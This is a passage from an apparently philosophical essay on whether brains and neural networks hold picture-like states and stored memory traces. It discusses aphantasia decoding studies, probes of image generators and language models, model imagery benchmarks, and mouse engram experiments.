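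Some reconstructions do provide evidence about layout. Mario Senden and colleagues (2019) asked people to imagine letters such as H and T. They had already measured which part of the visual field each small piece of early visual cortex responds to, so they could plot each piece's activity at that position. The plots resembled the imagined letters. The shape in these plots comes largely from where the activity was, so the result supports a map-like layout during imagery much better than a generated photograph would. It doesn't show whether any later stage uses the layout.

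### Rotation and memory without images

If people needed to experience an image to do these tasks, people with aphantasia should do them badly. Monzel and colleagues estimate that about 3–5% of people have aphantasia. Most of them report faint imagery, and only about 0.7% of the population report none.

Response times in mental rotation can reveal that someone is using a different method even when their accuracy is normal. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes a man, MX, who suddenly lost the ability to picture his wife's face. He was as accurate at rotation as ten men of similar age and occupation. Their response times rose with the angle as usual, but his rose up to 40° and then stayed level until 160°. He said he was visually comparing the angles between the objects.

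The people with lifelong aphantasia whom Phillips discusses showed the usual rise with angle, so they probably weren't using MX's method. If Phillips is right that they have spatial imagery, they may use a vehicle that is depictive in the way a floor plan is, without an experience like seeing. Results from other tasks fit this. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes an experiment by Liu and Bartolomeo in which participants compared things from memory, judging, for example, whether a beaver or a fox is longer. People with aphantasia were as accurate as others but slower, except in judgements about spatial layout. Monzel and colleagues report that performance on scanning tasks is usually related to a preference for spatial thinking and not to how vivid a person's images are.

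Normal performance on a memory task also doesn't require vivid images. Weber and colleagues recruited 20 people with strong imagery and 20 with weak imagery, and asked them to turn a new striped pattern to the angle they remembered. The groups didn't differ significantly in precision, although the evidence that they were equally precise was weak. The decoder worked about equally well for both groups, and it also worked for the five participants whose scores were in the range for aphantasia. In both groups, people with more decodable activity remembered the angle more precisely (the overall correlation was 0.73). This suggests that the activity helps people remember, but the researchers didn't test this by changing the activity.

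Lacking mental imagery does seem to affect memories of one's own life. *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* compares 14 people with aphantasia to 16 others. Those with aphantasia described past events in less detail and with less confidence. But Monzel and colleagues cite evidence that these memories are no less accurate.

### Visual cortex without a reported image

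Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, asked people with and without aphantasia to imagine striped patterns. In both groups, they could decode equally well from V1 activity which pattern a person was trying to imagine. They then trained a decoder on activity recorded while people saw patterns and tested it on activity while they tried to imagine them. This cross-decoding worked for people with ordinary imagery but failed for people with aphantasia. Each half of V1 normally processes the opposite half of the visual field, but in people with aphantasia the informative activity was on the same side as the pattern they were trying to imagine.

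UNSW's press release, *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), describes V1 as processing picture-like information and states that any images produced in aphantasia remain unconscious. This goes further than the results, which show only that V1 carried information about the pattern.

The philosopher Andrea Blomkvist makes a more detailed objection in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?*, arguing that an unconscious image of a striped pattern should have the same content and format as seeing the pattern, so cross-decoding should succeed. Since it failed, the content or the format must be different. If the content is different, it is hard to see how the state could help someone remember the pattern. If the format is different, it is unclear why the state should be called imagery. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*,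 similarly object that the activity does not resemble perception in the way researchers normally expect of imagery.

Failed cross-decoding isn't conclusive either, because a decoder trained on one side of the brain could miss a picture on the other side, or one that had shifted or become distorted. Blomkvist treats a distorted representation as a difference in format. But a map printed upside down is still a map, so a shift in position doesn't by itself make a vehicle less depictive. To find out whether the pattern is still depictive, researchers would have to test whether its neighbouring parts still correspond to neighbouring parts of V1.

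Other results are mixed. *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery* describes an experiment in which blindfolded people listened to sounds. In people with aphantasia, a decoder could identify the sound from V1 when they listened, although they reported no images, but not when they tried to imagine what they heard. Hong and Yoon (2026), in *Aphantasia*, report decoding the angle of imagined stripes from early visual cortex in three people with aphantasia. The sample is very small, and the arrows showing which angle to imagine were tilted at that angle, so the decoder may have picked up traces of the arrows.

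A decoder trained and tested on remembering can succeed whether or not remembering resembles seeing, so the successes of Hong and Yoon and of Weber and colleagues are consistent with the failure of cross-decoding.

Even successful cross-decoding may not depend on anything picture-like. In the preprint *Dissociating internal representations underlying knowing and experiencing*, Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025) showed people two images, told them which one to visualise, and then asked whether a test image matched it exactly. People with aphantasia were as fast and accurate as others. A decoder trained on activity in higher visual areas while people saw images could identify, during the imagery phase, whether a person had an animal or a large object in mind. The researchers found no difference in the decoder's accuracy between the groups.

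Tian and colleagues point out that cats are more similar to dogs than to tables, both in how they look and in how people talk about them. Cross-decoding could work if brain activity reflected either kind of similarity, so they compared the activity with CLIP, an AI model with one part for images and another for captions. In parts of the fusiform gyrus, the activity matched the caption part in people with and without imagery. In a region on the side of the left hemisphere, activity that matched the image part was linked to having imagery. A match with the image part is evidence that the activity reflects how things look, which concerns its content, not its layout.

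Together, these studies give good evidence that people can remember visual details and compare shapes without an experience like seeing. They neither show nor rule out that such people have unconscious pictures.

### Who looks at the picture?

A painting does nothing until somebody looks at it, so an inner picture seems to need an inner viewer. If that viewer also sees by means of inner pictures, he needs another viewer inside him, and so on without end. Philosophers have long used this regress to argue against inner pictures, and so did behaviourists, who wanted to do without inner copies of the world altogether.

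Kosslyn replied that using a picture doesn't require seeing it. *Imagery, Mental* explains that he defined scanning, zooming and similar operations as functions a computer could perform, each made up of simpler steps. For example, suppose the island grid also shows which squares are water, and a program has to find out whether someone could walk from the hut to the well. The program marks the hut's square, then at each step marks every land square that shares a side with a marked one. If it reaches the well, the answer is yes, and the number of steps is the length of the shortest walk. With no water in the way, this takes seven steps, because the well is three squares across and four up from the hut. If the program runs out of land squares to mark before reaching the well, the answer is no.

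Each step only checks whether a square is land and whether its neighbour has a mark. The answer depends on the layout, and longer walks take more steps, but no part of the program sees the island or recognises a lake. The regress objection therefore fails against processes like this. It would also apply to Pylyshyn's inner descriptions, which would need an inner reader if inner pictures needed an inner viewer.

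This shows that a brain could use an inner picture, but not that any brain does. V1 may be laid out like a map only because keeping cells that work together close to each other shortens their connections. If someone could move the cells without changing their connections or signals, the brain would presumably work as before. To show that imagery uses the map, researchers would need evidence that processing moves from each location to its neighbours. For example, they could look for activity that travels across V1 as someone scans from the hut to the well, and test whether disrupting a point halfway along interrupts the scan.

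## Picture-like states in neural networks

Many networks that process photographs contain states laid out like pictures, because engineers built them that way. In a convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, each unit in the first layer receives input from one small patch of the photograph, and the units form a grid in the same order as the patches. Neighbouring units therefore stand for neighbouring parts of the photograph. Each unit in the next layer receives input from a small patch of that grid, so later layers process neighbouring units together. Kosslyn's account of depictive format requires both of these features.

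### Equivariance

The formal version of this idea is equivariance. A state is equivariant if a change to the input always produces a matching change in the state:

f(Tx) = T′f(x)

Here x is the input and f is the computation that turns it into an internal state. T is a change to the input, such as a shift to the right, and T′ is the matching change to the state.

Suppose the input is a row of five pixels, with 1 for bright and 0 for dark. A layer subtracts from each pixel the value of the pixel on its left, treating the first pixel's missing neighbour as dark. If only the second pixel is bright, the input is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the layer's state is (0, 1, −1, 0, 0). If the bright pixel moves one place to the right, the state becomes (0, 0, 1, −1, 0), which is the old state moved one place to the right.

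But satisfying the equation doesn't guarantee a picture. The table compares this layer with two others that also satisfy the equation when one bright pixel moves along the row.

| What the layer computes | Second pixel bright | Third pixel bright | Matching change T′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between neighbours | 0, 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, −1, 0 | move one place right |
| Position of the bright pixel | 2 | 3 | add 1 |
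| Total brightness | 1 | 1 | no change |

Only the differences have parts that stand for parts of the row. The position is a single number, so it has spatial content but no picture-like layout. The total carries no information about where the bright pixel is. Networks that recognise objects often start with states like the differences and end with states more like the total, because the answer should be "cat" wherever the cat is in the photograph.

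Some image networks have less of a picture-like layout built in. An image transformer cuts a photograph into square patches and keeps a vector for each, but every patch can exchange information with every other. A researcher can arrange the vectors in a grid, but she would need more evidence to show that the network treats neighbouring patches as neighbours.

### Depth in an image generator

It isn't surprising that a grid of activations copies the brightness of a photograph. It would be more interesting if the grid also showed something that no pixel records directly, such as how far away each part of the scene is.

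Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for picture-like states in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. They used an early version trained without depth information, generated images in 15 steps and kept 617 of them. Two other AI models then estimated which pixels belonged to the main object and how far away each part of the scene was. The researchers used these estimates as labels to train linear probes.

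Each probe applied the same weights at every position in the grid of activations, so it could predict a chair-shaped region only if the activations contained a chair-shaped pattern. The researchers scored the overlap between the predicted object and the label from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). At the last step the average was 0.85, compared with at most 0.30 for a network with random weights. The average had already reached 0.84 at step 5, when the unfinished image still looked very noisy. In one example, the depth probe recovered the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while the separate depth model couldn't do so from the unfinished image until step 11.

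They then tested whether the generator used this layout. They kept the text prompt and starting noise the same and altered the activations in the first five steps until the probe placed the object somewhere else. The object usually moved in the finished image too. Its median overlap with the new position was 0.69, compared with a baseline of 0.46. Changing the depth map also changed the depth of the finished scene in the intended direction.

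This is good evidence of a picture-like state that the network uses downstream. But the effect was incomplete, and adjusting so many activations at once may have changed more than the object's position.

### Pictures made by researchers

Some well-known pictures "from inside" neural networks are evidence of what activates a unit, rather than of picture-like states in the network. In feature visualisation, which Chris Olah and colleagues described in detail in 2017, a researcher chooses a unit and starts with an image of random noise. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, changes the pixels to increase that activation, and repeats this many times. The result may be an image full of dog-like snouts and eyes.

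The researcher made this image, and the network didn't contain it. The unit's state is a single number, say 8.3, with no parts that correspond to the snout or eyes in the image. How the image looks also depends on her other choices. Without extra constraints, the program often produces fine patterns that look like noise to people, so researchers add rules that favour smoother or more natural images. Feature visualisation can help show what a unit responds to, which is evidence about its content, but it doesn't show that the unit or its layer is laid out like a picture.

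### Coordinates, circles and curves

Networks can also keep track of space without a picture-like layout. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, fine-tuned BAGEL, a model that can both write and draw, to solve small mazes in words. They replaced each maze position in its reasoning with a special marker. Probes could predict the missing coordinates almost perfectly from the activations at these markers, although the model had neither written the coordinates nor drawn the maze. Probes on a network with random weights did no better than guessing. Such coordinates don't need to be laid out like a picture, just as the list of landmarks on the island doesn't.

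Other activations form shapes that are easy to mistake for pictures. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024) found that when language models process the days of the week, part of the activation for each day lies on a circle, with the days in order. A model could use this circle to work out which day comes two days after Saturday. Neighbouring days on an even circle are about 51° apart, so a turn of about 103° from Saturday leads to Monday. When the researchers changed the activation's position on the circle, the model's answers to such questions changed accordingly.

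Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a curve with spatial content in the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. As this number grows, the activations move along this curve.

The circle and the curve appear only when a researcher collects activations from many inputs and plots them together. While the model processes "Monday", its state is at one point on the circle and doesn't include the other six. To be a picture, a single state would have to contain all the parts at once, as a wall calendar shows the whole week. The circle is a structural correspondence, because the relations among the possible states match the relations among the days, and the model uses this match.

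Stable Diffusion's grid is picture-like, and interventions suggest that the generator uses its layout. The Othello network is harder to classify. One state covers all 64 squares, but it is unclear whether later layers use the squares' arrangement.

### Imagery tasks given in words

Researchers can't inspect the activations of most commercial models, so some have tested the models on tasks that people seem to solve with mental images. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) adapted the task in which people mentally combine shapes, such as a D and a J to make an umbrella. It kept 12 of the original items and added 48 new ones, which the models couldn't have seen in training. In one new item, two lowercase o's touch side by side, with another o on top and a v underneath. "Ice cream" and "balloons" are both reasonable answers.

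The models read the instructions as text, and 100 people heard them as recordings. Each person answered 15 items without drawing anything. Another 376 people rated, from 1 to 5, how well each answer described a drawing of the intended shape. The final score was the average of their ratings and the researchers' own.

| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
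| People | 2.85 |
| o3, drawing each step | 2.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

McCarty and Morales count o3 among the models that beat people, but its lead misses the significance threshold they set to allow for multiple comparisons (p = 0.0067, where they required p < 0.0028). The leads of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro do meet it. McCarty and Morales's own ratings also make up half of every score, and they knew the intended answers.

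McCarty and Morales consider three explanations. The models may reason entirely in a language-like format, using what people have written about shapes. The models may have learned about shapes from images during training but store this knowledge in a language-like format. Or they may form inner pictures. McCarty and Morales favour a language-like format. They point out that GPT-5 did better when it could reason at greater length, and that drawing each step made o3 do worse. They also mention Phillips's distinction between spatial and object imagery, which suggests that a model might represent where the parts are without representing how they look.

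None of this shows whether the models' internal states are picture-like. A longer chain of reasoning might help because the model writes out coordinates, or because it updates some spatial layout in its activations with each word. o3's difficulty with drawings may be due to a weak image generator and reveal little about its other states. The scores would show that the task can be solved without inner pictures only if there were separate evidence that the models had none. Even then, people might solve it differently, although the one participant who reported no imagery at all had the fifth-highest score of the hundred.

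Models do much worse on some puzzles that are hard to put into words. *MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) includes several such puzzles. In one, a red car has to get out of a crowded car park where the vehicles stand at odd angles. At the hardest level, the models tested did no better than chance when given the image. Five doctoral students, two of them co-authors, solved over 60%. But when given a text list of each vehicle's position, size and angle, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people, even though people would find the list far harder to use than the picture. The models' difficulty therefore seems to lie in getting the layout from the image and keeping track of it, rather than in planning the moves.

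### Drawing as a step in reasoning

Some models can now draw pictures while they work on a problem. The model turns each drawing back into activations before it continues, much as a person looks at her own sketch. The drawings are clearly pictures, and researchers can test whether they affect the answer.

*Sketch, Don't Paint* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's drawings help it reason, using ThinkMorph, a version of BAGEL trained to reason in words and pictures. The researchers kept everything before the drawing the same and removed or replaced the drawing itself. Without the drawing, accuracy on mazes fell from 72.2% to 24.2%. Replacing it with a blank grey image or a copy of the original maze was little better than having no drawing, while a rough sketch made in 8 steps instead of 49 gave 69.7%. The drawing helped because it showed the route, and fine detail added little.

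On four other tests, including jigsaw puzzles and charts, removing the drawing made little difference. In 41% of the problems on one jigsaw test, the model stated its answer before it drew anything. On a test of finding small details in large photographs, removing the drawing raised accuracy from 58.1% to 64.9%.

A bad drawing can mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly. In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) paired image generators with models that answer questions about images. The answering model described a picture that would help, the generator drew it, and the answering model then used both the original image and the drawing. Across 13 pairings and ten tasks, this lowered accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points. In one experiment on finding small details, a model scored 60.2% with its own description of a helpful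 picture, 58.6% when it also saw the original image a second time, and 49.7% when it saw a generated image instead of the second copy. The loss therefore came mainly from what the generated image showed rather than from having an extra image to process. The clearest gains were on questions about whether an object would fit in a particular place, perhaps because the drawing could show the object there.

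Wu and colleagues got more positive results by training copies of BAGEL to reason in different ways. The copies that drew pictures did better than those that used only words at predicting where the holes would be in a folded and punched sheet of paper, where a bouncing ball would end up, and how a stack of cubes would look from another side. Drawing gave no clear advantage on mazes.

This is compatible with ThinkMorph's heavy dependence on its maze drawings, because the two studies tested different things. ThinkMorph had learned to put the route in its drawings, so it failed when researchers removed them. A model that has learned to solve mazes in words doesn't need the drawings. *See2Think* (2026) makes a similar distinction, reporting that corrupting a picture may strongly affect a model's answer even when the picture helps the model very little.

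### "Visual" vectors

Instead of drawing an image, other systems insert a few vectors into their reasoning. Developers train these vectors to resemble the ones an image encoder produces for a helpful picture, such as a close-up of the relevant part of a photograph. They call the vectors visual because the training targets come from an image encoder, but this does not establish whether the vectors have a picture-like format. One method averages over parts of the close-up, so even vectors that matched their targets exactly might preserve little of its layout.

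Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four such models. They replaced the vectors with zeros, random noise or vectors from an unrelated image, or left them out. For every model, on both main tests, at least one of these changes left accuracy within 2 percentage points of normal. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, also found that changing the vectors had little effect on most answers, and that the vectors hardly varied between questions. A model they trained to describe the helpful picture in words did better than one of the vector-based models trained on the same data.

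Viveiros and colleagues think training is part of the reason. A model can usually get everything in a close-up from the original photograph, so it has little to gain from using the vectors. They therefore trained a model on puzzles about rotating shapes, in which the helpful picture showed a rotation that was not in the original image. The model solved 86% of the puzzles when given vectors computed from the correct picture, but only 25%, which is chance, when the vectors were replaced with zeros. It had learned to depend on the vectors, but it couldn't produce good ones itself. It solved only 33% with its own vectors, which were almost the same for every puzzle.

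## Information stored in memory

A cook who once burned her hand with hot oil still has a scar. A doctor may be able to tell from the scar roughly what happened. But the cook steps back when she sees oil smoking in a pan because the accident also changed her brain. That change can go unused for months until she meets a similar situation.

### What counts as storage

To store information, a system must change in a way that depends on what it experienced. The change must outlast the experience, even when nothing is using it. A later cue must then make the change affect behaviour in a way that fits what happened. A cook's burn scar fails this last condition because, although it may weaken her grip, it would do that whatever had burned her.

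Andonovski's *Engrams as Mental Files* takes a similar list of an engram's properties from the neuroscientist Sheena Josselyn and colleagues. That list also includes carrying "information, or content" about the experience. This wording doesn't separate information from content, although a scar carries information about the burn that caused it and can't misrepresent it.

The change also has to stay in whoever had the experience. Suppose a man tells his sister about a childhood holiday, forgets it completely, and hears about it from her years later. The holiday helped cause what he now believes, but the information survived only in his sister. The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher (1966) wanted to exclude such cases of relearning, which they thought were common among people's "recollections" of early childhood. On their theory, which Michaelian and Robins (2018) call the classical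 causal theory, someone remembers an event only if she experienced it, she now represents it, and the experience helped cause that representation through a memory trace, the usual term in philosophy for an engram.

### Copies and dispositions

A system can store something without keeping a copy of it. If someone folds a sheet of paper and flattens it again, it will fold more easily along the crease. The paper has kept a disposition to fold there, but it contains no copy of its earlier folded shape. Still, people naturally think of a stored memory as a copy. Hutto (2016), in *Remembering without stored contents*, finds an early version of this idea in Augustine, who wrote of vast palaces of memory filled with images of things he had perceived. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner rejected the storage metaphor altogether, although the paper example only counts against the idea that storage requires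 a copy.

A network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982 stores patterns in this way. Take four units, each of which can be 1 or −1, and two patterns to store:

A = (1, 1, −1, −1)

B = (1, −1, 1, −1)

Every pair of units has a connection. For each pattern, we multiply the values of the two units and add the result to their connection, so the strength of the connection between units i and j is

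w_ij = A_i A_j + B_i B_j

Units have no connection to themselves. This procedure is the same as adding the patterns' outer products and setting the diagonal to zero.

| Connection between units | Contribution from A | Contribution from B | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 and 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

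Only two connections remain. To recall a pattern, each unit sums the other units' values, weighted by the connection strengths. The unit becomes 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if the sum is negative.

Suppose the network receives A with the second value missing, (1, 0, −1, −1). Unit 2 is connected only to unit 3, so its sum is −2 × −1 = 2 and it becomes 1, which restores A. If the network instead receives (1, 0, 1, −1), the sum is −2 × 1 = −2 and unit 2 becomes −1, which restores B.

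The same two connections store both patterns, without containing a copy of either. The connection between units 2 and 3 only makes those units take opposite values, which they do in both patterns, so the information that distinguishes A from B has to come from the cue. If the cue leaves out both unit 2 and unit 3, as in (1, 0, 0, −1), both sums are zero and don't determine which pattern to retrieve. If we delete the connection between units 2 and 3, the network can no longer fill in unit 2 in either pattern.

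The network has still stored something, because its response depends on which patterns it received. If we had given it (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) instead, the two remaining connections would each be 2, and the first cue would have set unit 2 to −1. But the connections don't fully record which patterns the network received. Reversing every sign in A gives (−1, −1, 1, 1), and storing this pattern with B produces the same connections as storing A with B. That network would also complete the first cue to A, a pattern it had never received.

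In larger networks, including language models, contributions seldom cancel so neatly, but many patterns can still share the same connections.

### Reactivating cells from a past experience

To study an engram in an animal, researchers first have to find the cells that took part in learning. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, looked for them in the dentate gyrus. Only about 2–4% of cells in this part of the hippocampus become active when an animal is in any one place. The researchers altered mice so that active cells there would produce a protein that makes a cell fire under blue light. A drug in the mice's food kept the cells from making the protein, so the researchers could choose when to tag active cells by withdrawing the drug.

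They first put the mice in one box and checked that light had little effect on them. They then withdrew the drug for two days and gave the mice foot shocks in a different box. Finally, they restored the drug and returned the mice to the first box. When the light was on, the mice froze about 15% of the time. Freezing is a sign of fear, and mice usually freeze about 60% of the time when they return to a box where they received shocks.

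The method may partly explain the gap between these figures. During the two days without the drug, cells that were active before the shocks were also tagged. When the researchers shortened this period to one day, freezing under light rose to about 25%. In another group, they tagged and lit cells on both sides of the brain instead of one, and freezing rose to about 35%.

Light didn't cause freezing in mice that had visited the second box without receiving shocks, or in mice whose tagged cells lacked the light-sensitive protein. In another group, the researchers tagged cells while the mice explored a harmless place and later shocked the mice elsewhere. Activating these cells with light didn't make the mice freeze. The freezing therefore depended on which cells the light activated, not just on the light or a past shock.

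This is good evidence that the tagged cells belong to a system that stored something about the shocks. Liu and colleagues point out that it doesn't show these cells are necessary for recall, because other parts of the hippocampus might do the same job. Christine Denny and colleagues later provided evidence on that point. According to the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, they used light to silence tagged cells in the dentate gyrus during recall, and the mice showed less fear.

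It is less clear what the activity is about. Liu and colleagues think that the tagged cells store the place and that another brain region, the amygdala, connects the place with the shock. But a mouse would also freeze if the activity meant "danger", or if it triggered freezing without being about anything.

### Creating a false memory

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) provided evidence in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* that the cells' activity is specific to a place. They tagged cells that were active while mice explored box A. The next day they gave the mice shocks in box B while using light to reactivate the cells tagged in box A. When the mice returned to box A, they froze more than they had before, although they had never received a shock there. They didn't freeze more in box C, which was new to them.

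This group had eight mice. Six others, whose tagged cells didn't respond to light, went through the same procedure and didn't show the effect. In a second experiment, the mice also visited box C before the shocks, but the researchers still lit only the cells from box A. These mice later froze in box A and not in box C.

Lighting the cells thus partly substituted for being in box A during learning. It also partly displaced learning about the real location, since these mice froze less in box B than mice shocked without the light. The effect was not limited to freezing, because in a separate test mice avoided a chamber after the researchers had lit the cells associated with it during shocks elsewhere.

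The method didn't work in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. About 30% of active CA1 cells were the same in two different boxes, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that CA1 may distinguish places more by the timing of its activity than by which cells are active.

The mouse's freezing and avoidance don't establish that it has a false memory. The mouse may falsely represent that it received a shock in box A. It may instead expect a shock there, or find the place frightening because the cells for box A now activate the amygdala. All three would explain the behaviour, but only the first is about the past.

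A false association can also form without artificial stimulation. *The future of integrative neuroscience* describes work by Lau and colleagues, who found that engram cells remain unusually excitable for several hours after a mouse learns to connect a signal with a shock. A second, neutral signal presented during this period produced an engram that partly overlapped with the first, and the mice then associated the neutral signal with the shock.

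### A memory that survived amnesia

A mouse that no longer reacts to a box where it received shocks may have lost the stored information, or the box may no longer activate that information. In 2015 Tomás Ryan and others in the same laboratory found a way to distinguish these possibilities. They tagged cells in the dentate gyrus while mice received shocks, then immediately injected some of the mice with anisomycin, which blocks the production of new proteins and normally causes amnesia for recent events.

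A day later, the mice that had received anisomycin froze much less in the box than mice injected with salt water. The next day, the researchers put both groups in a different box and lit the tagged cells, and the groups froze about equally. When the researchers returned them to the original box a day after that, the anisomycin mice still had amnesia. Lighting the tagged cells could also bring back the fear eight days after training.

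The researchers checked that the light's effect depended on earlier learning. When they disrupted CA1 activity during the shocks, so that the mice didn't learn normally, lighting the tagged cells later had no such effect.

They also repeated the false-memory procedure with amnesic mice. They tagged cells in a harmless box, injected anisomycin, and later shocked the mice elsewhere while activating those cells with light. The mice then froze in the harmless box about as much as mice without amnesia. Whatever survived the drug was therefore specific to a place, and returning to that place could activate it again after the new learning.

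Many neuroscientists have thought that the brain stores memories by strengthening synapses, the junctions through which cells influence one another. In mice without amnesia, tagged cells had stronger synapses than their neighbours. In the amnesic mice they did not, yet the memory was still recoverable. In both groups, tagged cells in the dentate gyrus were more likely to connect to tagged cells in CA3, the next region along, than to other cells there. Ryan and colleagues proposed that the pattern of connections stores the information, while stronger synapses help ordinary cues retrieve it.

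The experiment shows that stored information can outlast the ability to recall it. It supports the proposal about connections less directly, because the researchers didn't change those connections to see whether the memory changed. In *Where is the engram*, Ryan also suggests that many cases of amnesia in people, including in Alzheimer's disease, result from lost access to engrams. But the mice's tagged cells were intact, whereas a disease that kills cells may destroy the information they stored.

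Information can be stored for a mouse even if only an experimenter's laser can trigger its retrieval. Tree rings are informative only to an onlooker, whereas the mouse's own brain can use what it stores. The laser only makes some cells fire, and the rest of the brain then responds much as it does in ordinary recall. When Ryan and colleagues lit tagged cells in the dentate gyrus of amnesic mice, tagged cells in CA3 and the amygdala became active again, as they did in mice without amnesia. So the amnesic mice still had the machinery to use the information, but the usual cue no longer set it off.

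### Engrams that spread and change

Freezing is a crude measure of what a mouse remembers. *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* reports an experiment that used a more informative measure, the time mice spent exploring an object that had been moved. Mice briefly learned where some objects were, and a day later they no longer showed any memory of the locations. The researchers moved one object and used light to stimulate the connections from tagged CA3 cells to CA1. The stimulated mice spent more time exploring the moved object than the unmoved one, while mice without light stimulation showed less of a preference.

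To respond this way, a mouse has to be sensitive to the difference between the old and new layouts, and a general state of alarm wouldn't help with that. The result is therefore better evidence of spatial content than freezing is, though it doesn't show how the brain stores the layout.

Engram cells meet one of the two requirements for the most demanding sense of "representation" that The Transmitter describes, because light can activate them when their original cause is absent. The other requirement is flexible, abstract content. To test for it, researchers would need to see whether a mouse can use the same memory for several different purposes, such as finding an object and planning a detour around it.

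A single memory also involves several brain regions. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions* describes reactivating tagged cells at different frequencies in different parts of the brain. Earlier work had found that tagged cells in CA1 and the prefrontal cortex respond better to 4 pulses of light a second than to 20, although 20 works well in the dentate gyrus. A region can therefore appear to store nothing because researchers stimulated it at the wrong frequency.

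The dentate gyrus keeps producing new cells in adult mice, and *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* cites evidence that these cells gradually make engrams less specific, so that a mouse reacts to similar places in the same way. Ko and colleagues found that preventing the growth of new cells kept memories precise, while encouraging it made them more general sooner. Yet researchers have also used light to bring back memories that mice formed in infancy and seemed to have forgotten as adults.

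### Whether a trace has content

When the cook sees smoking oil and recalls the accident, her recollection is about the accident and could be wrong about it. That doesn't show that her memory trace was about the accident during the months when she wasn't thinking of it. The trace might have had content all along, or it might only have helped produce the recollection when she saw the oil.

Martin and Deutscher thought that a trace must be a structural analogue of the event, meaning that its structure mirrors the event's. Later defenders of the causal theory replaced this with traces spread across many connections, as in the Hopfield network. Robins (2016), in *Representing the past*, argues that they can't do this and keep the theory, because it needs a separate causal chain from each event to the memory of it, and such traces don't provide one.

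The Hopfield network is a small example of the problem. When it restores unit 2 in A, it relies on a connection of −2, half of which came from storing B. Both experiences contributed to the recall of A, and the connection's value doesn't show which half came from which. Robins adds that how a trace gets its content is a separate question from what makes it a trace of one past event rather than some other representation.

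Andonovski is more hopeful about separate traces. On his account, an engram is like a file, with an index in the hippocampus that points to details elsewhere in the brain. The file is about the event that led the brain to open it, whatever details it contains. This explains how someone can remember a particular birthday party and be wrong about the colour of the cake. He also argues that a trace can be spread over many cells and still be distinct from other traces.

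The mouse experiments give this some support, because two boxes activated almost entirely different cells in the dentate gyrus. The 30% overlap in CA1 supports it less, and different cells may still share connections further on. Andonovski also cites studies in which people tend to remember or forget the details of an event together. This would be expected if the details were in one file, but a Hopfield network, which has no files, also restores a whole pattern from part of it.

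Other philosophers doubt that traces need content, or that remembering requires traces at all. *Simulationism and Memory Traces* (De Brigard, 2025) contrasts the causal theory with simulationism, which treats remembering as a way of imagining the past. Kourken Michaelian, simulationism's best-known defender, argues that a reliable memory system could accurately represent an event without using information from the person's own experience of it. He accepts that traces normally play a part in remembering, and denies only that remembering requires a causal link to the event. Andonovski lists De Brigard among those who have proposed a more minimal idea of a trace.

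Hutto and Anco Peeters make the stronger claim that memory traces have no content. They base this on their radical enactivism, the view that basic forms of cognition don't involve content. According to Michaelian and Sant'Anna's *Memory without content*, Hutto and Peeters think their claim conflicts with both the causal theory and its simulationist rival, because both still assume that traces have content.

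A causal theory could give up that assumption. In *Predicting the past from minimal traces*, Markus Werning has proposed that a trace is a sparse causal link to an earlier experience, with no representational content of its own. On this view, the brain uses the link to work out what probably happened, much as it uses limited sensory input to work out what is in front of it. *The Constructive Trace Theory of Memory* similarly treats "memory trace" as a name for a kind of causal connection, and holds that the representation forms in response to a cue.

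*From Minimal Traces to Scenarios of the Past* tests Werning's idea in a computer model. One network compresses a scene into a minimal trace, and another uses general knowledge to rebuild the scene from it. The paper takes the results to support the view that remembering doesn't require traces with representational content. But if the model rebuilds a beach from one trace and a street from another, the traces must carry information about which scene each came from. The model can show that this information needn't be organised into parts that stand for sand or houses. Whether the trace still has some content depends on what content requires besides carrying information.

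For many purposes, it may be enough to say that a memory's content has several sources. Rugg and Renoult (2025) hold that what a person retrieves may only partly determine what she remembers. If the cook recalls a blue pan that was red, the error may have been in the trace since the accident, or the trace may have left out the colour and she filled it in from other pans she has owned. Someone who thinks traces have content can say that the trace was wrong in the first case and incomplete in the second. Someone who thinks they have none will say that the trace in the first case disposed her to think of a blue pan. She could behave the same way on either view, so experiments that only test recall can't decide between them.

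### Gallistel and readable storage

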